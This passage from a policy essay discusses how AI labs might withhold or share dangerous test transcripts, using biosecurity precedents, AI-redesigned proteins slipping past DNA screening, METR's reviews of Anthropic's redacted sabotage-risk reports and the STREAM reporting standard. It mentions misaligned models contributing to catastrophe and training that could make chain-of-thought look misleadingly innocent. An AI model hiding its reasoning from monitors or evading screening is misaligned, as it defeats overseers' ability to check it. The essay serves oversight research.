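Later experience has not clearly settled the dispute. Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the arguments over publication remained largely unresolved. They explained why the mutations would be important for surveillance, but gave no example of an outbreak the papers had helped to detect or prevent. No publicly known attack has been based on the papers either. That is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because very few people would attempt such an attack, and one success could be catastrophic.

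### The Dutch demand for an export licence

Dutch officials also wanted to control publication but had no law designed for that purpose, so they used export controls, which are meant to stop the spread of weapons but also cover some technical information. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012), the Dutch health minister told parliament on March 7 that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit. *Science* is an American journal, so Fouchier needed a permit to submit the final paper.

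Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, risking a fine of $102,000 and up to six years in prison, but eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence on April 27, as PoultryMed's *Dutch government approve publication of H5N1 study* (2012) reported. Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court.

The case depended partly on whether the work was basic research, which EU export rules exempt. Fouchier argued that it was, but he had also described it as a way to help prevent bird flu or develop vaccines, which made it sound more practical. On September 20, 2013, a district court ruled that the government had been right to demand a licence.

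An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015, without deciding whether the demand was lawful. The court held that Erasmus had no case because it had already received the licence it asked for. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said that most people involved still thought scientists needed a licence. Anyone who wanted to challenge the rule would have to refuse to apply for a licence, or apply and sue if denied one.

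The rule was also poorly suited to publication. Van der Bruggen explained that a scientist would not formally need a licence to publish in a Dutch journal with a Dutch owner, even though readers around the world might see the article within minutes. It was unclear how the rule would apply to a conference talk or an email. An AI lab that shares a transcript with a foreign evaluator could face similar uncertainty if export law covers the contents.

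Voluntary guidance had not prevented the dispute. Van der Bruggen had helped to develop a 2007 Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Fouchier had sat on the code's advisory board and believed the experiment complied with it. Under the code, scientists were supposed to think about misuse, but they could not use it to determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences later proposed a permanent commission to advise researchers. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its own export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy objected that neither office was independent.

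### The botulinum sequence withheld in 2013

In 2013, researchers reported what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. Existing antitoxins did not appear to work against it. They asked to publish their findings without the gene sequence, which might have helped someone produce the toxin, and the journal agreed because no treatment was available.

This looked like a much easier case than the flu papers. The dangerous information was a single item, and the researchers could remove it and still leave the rest of the paper understandable. A gene sequence is also much harder to guess than a familiar laboratory method, so leaving it out was more likely to keep it secret.

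But it also kept the sequence from scientists who could have checked the claim or developed a treatment. The researchers later shared the bacterium with other laboratories, which contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Scientists now consider the toxin a hybrid of known types, and existing antitoxins can neutralise it. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* adds that the antitoxins work much less efficiently against it than against the standard toxins, so the first report had some basis for concern.

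Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. They also quote a commentary arguing that it is unethical to hinder competitors' research for personal, professional or commercial reasons. The commentary does not show that the discoverers had such a motive, but withholding the sequence gave them an advantage whatever their reasons. AI labs are in a similar position when withholding a transcript for safety reasons also protects a trade secret.

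### How control moved from publication to funding

US officials concluded from the flu dispute that they needed to intervene earlier. In March 2012, the government began requiring agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if it might produce any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. An agency could ask for changes or refuse to fund the work. Epstein notes that this policy would have covered the H5N1 studies if it had existed when the researchers first proposed them.

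A stricter framework for H5N1 followed in February 2013. A proposal had to meet seven conditions before the health department would fund work likely to make the virus spread between mammals through the air. The resulting virus had to be one that could arise in nature, and there had to be no safer way to answer the question. The researchers also had to expect to share their results broadly, so the government was unlikely to fund an experiment if it expected to have to keep the results secret.

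These rules did not end the argument. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the board, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for some experiments on flu and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. A new review framework followed in 2017 and a broader policy in 2024.

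The current policy is much stricter. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the White House science office approved it on July 20, 2026, to replace the 2024 policy. It bars federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists increased transmissibility and changes in host range among the seven. The H5N1 experiments would therefore almost certainly not qualify for federal funding today.

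Some people who wanted tighter rules are unhappy with these. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news feature, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch warns that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The feature reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years.

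The government still enforces the policy through its funding, and covering privately funded research would require new legislation. AI labs pay for most of their own tests, so a similar rule would give the government little leverage over them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology but that the policy does not ban it.

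### What carries over to test transcripts

Fouchier and Kawaoka had written their papers for publication, so anyone who wanted to withhold the details had to give reasons. AI labs normally keep transcripts private, so outsiders have to argue for their release. No journal editor is waiting for the transcripts, and no public board reads all of them before the lab decides what to publish. METR came close to acting as such a board after the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI controlled what METR could see and quote.

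The biosecurity board could not give orders, but it had considerable influence. The journals waited for its advice, and the public could read its reasons and its vote. A lab could ask a similar panel to read the transcripts the lab wanted to withhold, and let the panel publish how many it had read, what it recommended and how far its members disagreed. The choice of members would matter, since the researchers and editors at the WHO meeting had an obvious interest in publication.

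Moving control to an earlier stage works less well for AI. If nobody funds an experiment that would create a dangerous virus, that virus may never exist, but canceling a dangerous capability test only keeps the lab from learning what the model can already do. Testers can still plan for publication before they begin. They could pair a dangerous task with a harmless one that requires similar skills, then publish the transcript of the harmless task and keep the other for vetted readers.

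Redaction may also do less harm to readers of a biological test report than to readers of the flu papers. Surveillance laboratories needed the exact mutations, but most readers of a test report don't need the laboratory instructions a model produced. They need to know what kind of help the model gave, whether it refused, how much a person assisted it and how experts graded the answer. A few outside specialists should still read the full answer, because a plausible procedure may not work. The botulinum case shows that a mistaken judgment of danger can last longer when few people can check it.

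The board's November 2012 draft listed four features that might justify restricting a paper. The board wrote the list for H5N1, but it also helps explain why hacking transcripts need different rules from biological ones.

| The board's test | Transcript of a software attack | Transcript of help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Could misuse cause substantial harm? | Depends on what the software controls and how many people use it | Yes, if the pathogen could cause an outbreak |
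| Could the harm come soon? | Often within days | Depends on how much laboratory work remains |
| Are defences missing or weak? | Usually until users install a fix | Possibly for years |
| Could someone misuse it with little extra information or skill? | Increasingly, with help from a capable model | Less certain, because laboratory work still requires practical skill |

The board did not require a paper to meet all four tests. A severe enough danger might justify restrictions even if the harm were distant or difficult to cause. That leaves room for judgment, but a lab could use the tests to defend almost any decision unless it explained how it had applied them.

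AI makes the fourth test harder to apply. In 2012, a reader needed expertise to fill the gaps in a redacted paper. A capable model may now supply some of that expertise, as the small models did when Aisle showed them the right section of code. Before releasing a redacted transcript, a lab could give it to several models and see whether they can restore the missing parts. It should publish the result only in general terms, since the restored text could be as dangerous as the original.

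For transcripts that fail the check, controlled access is the obvious alternative. In 2012 the journals, the board and the US government all wanted such a system, but they started looking for one only when the papers were almost ready to print. A later protein-design study did restrict its full data to approved readers.

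## A protein-design study whose full data went only to approved readers

Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to compare customers' orders with the genes of known toxins and pathogens before making them. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began testing whether AI could get dangerous proteins past this screening. By the time *Science* published the results, his team had a system for sharing data selectively, which the flu researchers of 2012 had lacked.

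### How redesigned proteins got past the screening

A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and different sequences can fold into similar shapes. Researchers can therefore use design software to change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. Screening software that checks for similarity to known sequences may not recognise the new version.

Horvitz first tried this with the toxin ricin, working with the Microsoft scientist Bruce Wittmann and David Baker, a protein designer at the University of Washington. They sent AI-generated sequences to four DNA synthesis companies before a workshop in October 2023, and nearly all the potentially harmful ones passed the companies' screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

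The full study, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), covered 72 dangerous proteins. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the team generated more than 75,000 variants of them, or roughly a thousand per protein. The screening tools' performance varied widely, and one missed most of the variants. The team then worked with the companies on software patches, after which the tools caught an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the original protein.

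That figure covers only the variants that computer predictions suggested might work, and many of the 75,000 would probably do nothing. The researchers did not make the toxins to check, which was the safe choice but leaves the number of dangerous variants uncertain. The remaining 3% also matters more than it would in most tests, because one working variant could be enough to cause harm.

The patches don't help with proteins unlike any the screeners know about. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' reactions for journalists, called predicting such proteins a significant challenge for the future.

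### From a private warning to a restricted archive

At the 2023 workshop, Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told the researchers they probably shouldn't distribute their paper on ricin. The researchers warned the companies privately and helped them improve their software. In December 2024 the team released a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, describing the process, results and recommendations. *Science* published the main paper on October 2, 2025, two years after the ricin test.

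Coordinated disclosure suited this case, unlike the flu papers, because the companies could install a patch before the public read about the problem.

Anyone can read the *Science* paper, but the team withheld the data and code that it considered hazardous. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds them. Horvitz explained the arrangement in a blog post when the paper came out:

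1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their affiliation and what they want to do with the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
3. An approved applicant signs a usage agreement, which includes nondisclosure terms.
4. IBBIS releases material from the appropriate tier. The lowest tier holds summaries that pose little risk, the next sensitive technical data, and the highest the software used to produce the variants.

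IBBIS can release material more widely when the risk subsides. If the organisation closes, another trusted body is supposed to take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the data and running the programme indefinitely. Horvitz believed that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse this kind of tiered access.

The restrictions can't stop a skilled person from producing similar variants, since Wittmann and colleagues used open-source design software. Their data could still save such a person a lot of work, especially by showing which variants the screening tools missed. Another screening company would need the same information to test its own product, so publishing all the data and withholding it from everyone would both have been poor choices.

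The arrangement lets scientists outside the original team apply to check the work, which avoids the main problem with withholding the botulinum sequence in 2013. But a researcher with no affiliation may struggle to convince a committee that they are legitimate. Few laboratories could afford to endow an archive, so the model may work only for wealthy sponsors. IBBIS is also not completely independent of the study, since the paper's second author, Tessa Alexanian, worked there. Regular reports of applications, refusals and waiting times would help show whether the committee treats applicants fairly, including those who want to challenge the paper.

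### Anthropic's redacted risk reports

Anthropic has tried something similar with far fewer readers. In October 2025, it published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a catastrophe (Anthropic, 2025). It judged this risk to be very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4. The company removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse a model or were commercially sensitive. METR and an internal review team could read the full text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

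In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assessed how much Anthropic had removed from the report, whether the company's stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The removed passages covered subjects such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. METR found the cuts small, clearly marked and justified on balance.

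METR asked Anthropic to summarise one hidden item, the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The final report then stated that METR had received an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. METR could not directly verify this estimate.

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five cuts in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again thought that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. But one passage that Anthropic had removed as "intellectual property" was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm to itself. These are small complaints, but a reader who sees only a footnote marking a gap could not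 raise them.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Claude Mythos Preview, has similar footnotes. In this report, Anthropic promised only that some unnamed external reviewers would see the full text. METR's *Updates* list reviews of earlier and later Anthropic reports up to November, but none of this one. Until a named reviewer publishes a verdict, the promise gives readers little reason to trust that the cuts were justified.

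### Mistakes that a second reader found

METR's most useful discoveries were about matters other than the redactions, such as how the model was trained. For the pilot report, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not taught the model to make its chain of thought look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

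METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account broadly matched the company's. One interview is better than none, but it offers little protection against a company determined to mislead.

A second mistake was in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The company argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR called the public statement inaccurate in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and expected Anthropic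 to correct it.

METR also saw the questionnaire. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it near zero. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, but agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including months of public use.

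Redaction marks such as black bars and footnotes show only what a company removed from a draft, not the evidence it never included, so they would not have alerted a reader to either problem. METR said it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave the unpublished survey material out of the February report. A reviewer who checks only the marked gaps could approve all of them and miss a misleading summary.

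### When most of the evidence is hidden

The next reviews were much harder for the public to evaluate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the danger that AI could greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI. The public version described Anthropic's research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

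The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But it made an uncertain estimate close to two sound like a clear result below it. Anthropic could have reported the uncertainty without revealing how it made the estimate.

METR published its conclusions on November 5. It agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more private information. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

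METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which was an improvement on just saying that something was missing. But it could not describe some of the omissions clearly without revealing what was left out. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

A named outsider helps least when it draws a conclusion from ambiguous evidence that readers can't see, because they must then trust its scientific judgment as well as its care and honesty. Care and honesty are enough when METR reports, for example, that five short passages contain training details. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies' claims about losing control of their models, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk and companies don't make standard claims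 that an auditor could verify. An accountant can confirm that a company has the money it reports, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether an AI model will try to undermine human control.

An advantage of the IBBIS archive is that several approved researchers can examine the same data and disagree, whereas Anthropic's readers had to rely largely on METR for the evidence the company removed. Even two or three teams reviewing the evidence separately would help, because any disagreement between them would show the public how much the conclusions depended on judgment, without revealing the evidence.

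### Independence, freedom to object and secure storage

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would start getting access like an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

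Critics don't think those conditions go far enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

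These objections are strong against treating METR as a regulator but weaker against its reviews of redacted reports, because a reviewer doesn't need power over a company to read a passage and describe what is missing. METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, such as its verdict on the February report. This is some evidence of independence, though we can't tell from it whether METR was gentler elsewhere. Money may constrain METR less than it did, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but Anthropic still decides whether METR gets access.

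Anthropic also had considerable power over what METR published:

| METR's review | What Anthropic could do before publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Remove sensitive information or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
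| Automated research section of the February report, May 2026 | Remove sensitive information or veto the whole review | No redactions |
| Misalignment section of the August report, October 2026 | Redact any part or veto the whole review | No redactions, but METR made minor changes after feedback |
| Independent assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Remove any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

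Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal report and agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced the broader access.

A company's right to veto is hard to reconcile with independent review, even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften criticism to avoid a veto. During the two reviews in spring 2026, however, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was examining the reports, so outsiders could have asked why if a review had failed to appear. METR's four-company pilot, with its silent withdrawals, had lacked this useful safeguard.

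Readers of a restricted archive need similar freedom. Their agreements can forbid revealing a dangerous sequence or a secret training method, but should let them say that they could not reproduce a result or that the published summary is misleading. The archive could check a draft for hazardous details within a fixed time, but neither it nor the original researchers should be able to block the draft's conclusion.

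Secure storage matters as much as the choice of readers, because a single theft could give the data to people nobody has vetted. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to visible only to certain staff. Even so, the bug in its transcript viewer made it possible to reach unpublished data. An archive that held transcripts from every major lab would attract more determined attackers, so it should keep the most dangerous material separate from its public website and store no more than its readers need.

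### Who could hold test transcripts

A lab could run its own reading room, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation. This would be quick to set up and would keep the material off other computers, but the lab could turn away its critics, which makes it a poor long-term host. METR would be more credible, although it would control access to the evidence behind its own verdicts and would rely on labs for future work. Government bodies such as the AI Security Institute have experience with dangerous material, but researchers from other countries might find it harder to get in.

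A university archive may be a better choice for most transcripts. SOMAR, the Social Media Archive at the University of Michigan, gives approved researchers access to data from Meta, the owner of Facebook. To use data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, researchers apply to the archive and work only in its virtual enclave, a secure workspace on the archive's computers. For the Meta Content Library, another collection, they apply through Meta's own system and choose between Meta's workspace and the archive's. The election study's arrangement is the better model for AI transcripts because the company does not handle the applications.

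An enclave would let researchers study an agent's reasoning without taking a copy that someone could use to train a competing model. But to search the longest transcripts, they would need capable models inside the enclave, preferably from more than one developer, and enough computing power to run them.

A lab could deposit all its transcripts from the few tests that most influenced a decision to release a model, plus a random sample from the rest. Storing every transcript would be impractical, and unnecessary for most questions. The host should draw the random sample itself from a complete list of runs, to avoid gaps like those in OpenAI's first selection for METR.

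Who should have access also depends on the risk. A transcript about growing a pathogen belongs with an organisation such as IBBIS, whose committee can judge whether an applicant needs biological details. For a hacking transcript, the software's maintainers most need access before a fix is out. If the main concern is trade secrets, the host could exclude employees of rival labs but admit academic critics who pose little commercial threat.

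Labs would probably have to pay for much of this, since they create the transcripts and benefit from keeping them out of public view. Microsoft's endowment is a sensible precedent because the company gave the money at the start. A host that depended on annual payments from a lab would have reason to worry about approving a reader who might embarrass the lab.

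## A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

Even a well-run archive would admit few readers. Everyone else would depend on the lab's summary, so it matters how informative a summary can be. Biology is a good place to find out because full transcripts are often too dangerous to publish, and many of the tests are sets of questions, which are easier to summarise than an agent's run of many hours.

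*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for these summaries, intended to let outsiders understand a test, criticise it and, where possible, repeat it. Most of the team worked at METR, SecureBio, Stanford University or GovAI, an AI governance research group. They consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies.

STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It doesn't fully cover red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely, or uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. It also applies only to the quality of reporting, so a lab could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

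### What a lab has to report

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. The first group covers the threat. A lab has to state who might misuse the model, what kind of weapon they might make and which of the model's abilities would help them. In one invented example, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science education, and the lab fears a model could give them expert advice on laboratory techniques.

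The lab must also state what score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose that score before running the test. A lab that chooses the score afterwards can always pick one just above the result. Finally, the lab must publish at least one question with a sample answer and note whether they are typical.

The criteria for the test itself cover the number of questions, their format and who wrote the answer key. If people graded the answers, the lab has to give their qualifications, how often they agreed and whether they knew which answers came from a model. If another model graded them, the lab has to name it and say whether anyone compared its grades with human experts' grades.

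The next item is elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model that gets one short attempt with no tools may score far below what a patient attacker could get from it. For full credit, a lab has to describe the prompts, tools, time limits and settings it used. It also has to list the active safeguards and any attempts to get around them.

A lab has to report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty with its results. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the highest score to usually be the most useful figures, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than many poor ones.

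A score of 60% means little without a comparison, so STREAM also has criteria for human baselines. The lab has to report how many people took the test, how it recruited them, and the time, tools and pay it gave them. Bored or rushed experts would score poorly, making the model look more dangerous than it is. A lab that didn't test people has to explain why and offer another comparison.

The last group concerns interpretation. The lab has to state its conclusion about the risk, which evidence led to it and what evidence would have changed it. It also has to disclose any notable disagreement among its staff and how much time they had to consider the results before the model's release. In the sample text, three of eight safety staff object to the conclusion and the lab explains how it responded.

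### Scoring and hazardous content

A report scores one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. It earns half a point for including everything on a list of minimum details, and a full point for also including most of a longer list. Markers grade each test separately, but can grade the interpretation once for the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough detail for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

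Only information in the report itself counts. If human scores appear only in the paper that introduced a benchmark, the lab loses the marks for them. This saves readers from searching other documents, but it seems too strict now that some labs publish their reasoning separately. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, includes a section on known chemical and biological weapons covering the threat, the models' abilities and the company's safeguards. A precise reference to such a section ought to earn the marks.

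A lab can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as the AI Security Institute, and prints that body's statement about them. It can also redact the sample question and answer, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. In one sample answer about modifying a pathogen, the lab replaced each procedure with a note of how many steps were missing and roughly how many words they took up. The lab adds that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

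This shows readers what kind of answer the model gave, but they have to rely on the graders to know whether the procedure would work. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting template also has a space for a high-scoring answer from the model, so even a standard for summaries includes a small piece of the transcript.

### How three labs scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them marked the report independently, and then the whole group settled any differences. They also invited the companies to object. The reports dated from April to June 2025, before STREAM came out, so the labs could not have followed it.

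For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risks. Anthropic's best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and Google's best result for Gemini was 5 of 19. Together, the labs at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, so each could have improved its report by copying the others.

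All three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Reed and colleagues' findings show how much a reader could learn about the same test from each report:

| STREAM item | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts' scores | Present | Present | Missing |
| Labelled confidence intervals | Missing | Missing | Present |
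| Sample question | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Full details of elicitation | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Specific results that would have changed the lab's conclusion | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The format of the questions also affected the result. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version apparently no longer distinguished between them. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but the case shows why a report needs to state the format.

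Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that Gemini had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Their comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. Reed and colleagues disclose this, so readers can allow for it.

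OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra also lets readers calculate how the model did on the questions it didn't refuse. Astra's scores on the 60-question test of practical know-how correspond to 38 questions without credit for refusals and 54 with it, so it apparently refused 16. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%, which is above OpenAI's warning level of 80%.

Readers can see from this that the headline score depends heavily on refusals. This result doesn't show that Astra had crossed the line, because the refused questions may have been harder, and the figure from only 44 answers is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The report also lacks the sample answer that STREAM requires.

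Reed and colleagues thought reporting had generally become more detailed over time. Governments have also begun to write guidance for AI evaluations in general. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments until March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmarks. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state what a test is for and to document their metrics, data and procedures.

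### The labs' own proposal for who should see what

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its members' preliminary thinking appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which came out in March, five months before STREAM. The proposal sorts information by who should receive it:

| Readers | Information |
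|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, the models tested, harmless or redacted example tasks, the main results and the study's limits |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results and the techniques used to enhance the model |
| Only those who need it to manage the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator and some government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

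Even the most restricted information would therefore sometimes reach someone outside the lab. A lab could also share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months, much as security researchers do with software flaws.

The Forum worries about information hazards and also about "attention hazards," which arise when a report alerts malicious people to a possibility they had overlooked. This is a good reason to keep full attack scenarios private, but a weaker reason to restrict what labs publish about how they interpret results. A lab would not help anyone make a weapon by explaining that a score above the expert average would have led it to add safeguards. STREAM handles this better because it requires labs to publish their reasoning but lets them remove the hazardous details.

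Deciding whether to publish elicitation methods is harder, because a full account of how testers got the most out of a model could help an attacker do the same. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts wanted labs to publish these techniques, but there was not enough agreement to recommend it. The Forum suggested that labs might at least disclose the hours they spent or their general approach. Those details would help readers tell a serious attempt from a quick one.

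The proposal also lets a test's result affect how much a lab publishes. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the lab might release little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts told the Forum that labs should reveal more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because details of a model's failure are less useful to attackers and the public needs to check the claim. That makes sense, but a lab with worrying results could use the same rule to avoid scrutiny. Labs should commit to publishing a minimum set of details before they know the result.

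The labs did not fully follow even the public part of the proposal. The Forum recommended publishing one example question from each benchmark, redacted if necessary, but none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded included one. OpenAI had already shown this was possible by publishing redacted questions in a 2024 study.

STREAM and the Forum's tiers cover only biological or chemical tests. A biology benchmark score, however well reported, can't reveal how widely a company uses an unreleased model, for instance. In June 2025, METR considered more broadly what information would make the risks from advanced AI visible, in a note called *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* METR's experience with four AI companies the following year suggests that the question remained open. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR called for clearer standards on what companies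 should disclose to evaluators and to the public.

### From a score to a conclusion

Critics of the labs' reports often complain more about missing reasoning than missing data. In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI judged that the model was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but not yet able to do so. However, o3 matched or beat the human experts on three of the four biology tests, and the fourth had become too easy to be informative. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put the model just below the threshold rather than above it.

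The same problem arose with an earlier model, o1-preview. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that an independent analyst could not tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice tests whether o1-preview met the company's definition of "high risk", and did not know whether OpenAI could tell either.

Publishing the o3 transcripts would not have answered this objection. They would have shown which questions the model got right, but not why OpenAI thought a model could do so well and still be of little use to a novice. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since multiple-choice questions are much easier than laboratory work and a beginner may not know what to ask. But the lab has to make that argument itself and explain what result would have changed its mind.

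More evidence does not necessarily help an outsider. METR (2026) had non-public material and still found fault with the argument in Anthropic's February report on automated research. A reader of a biology report could also have more evidence and still find the argument flawed.

Labs have given several reasons for publishing less than their critics want. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed. The companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share more with trusted parties, including their own governments. These terms are reasonable in principle, but each company decides what is disproportionate.

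Labs may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept that this can be justified while the science is so uncertain. They suggest that a lab could still publish examples of results that would probably raise its estimate of the risk, and could later change its mind if it explains why. That would answer much of the criticism without burdening the lab much.

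Some labs now support mandatory disclosure. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) argued that governments should require developers of the most capable models to use external evaluators and to keep disclosing results, risks and incidents. Such a rule would help only if developers had to disclose results in enough detail for others to dispute them.

### Results with and without safeguards

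FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, wants labs to report results both with and without safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that tests without safeguards measure the harm a model could do if someone stole it or got around its safeguards, while tests with safeguards measure how well they work. They found that most of the companies they examined reported only one or the other. OpenAI had reported both for o1, but Anthropic reported only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

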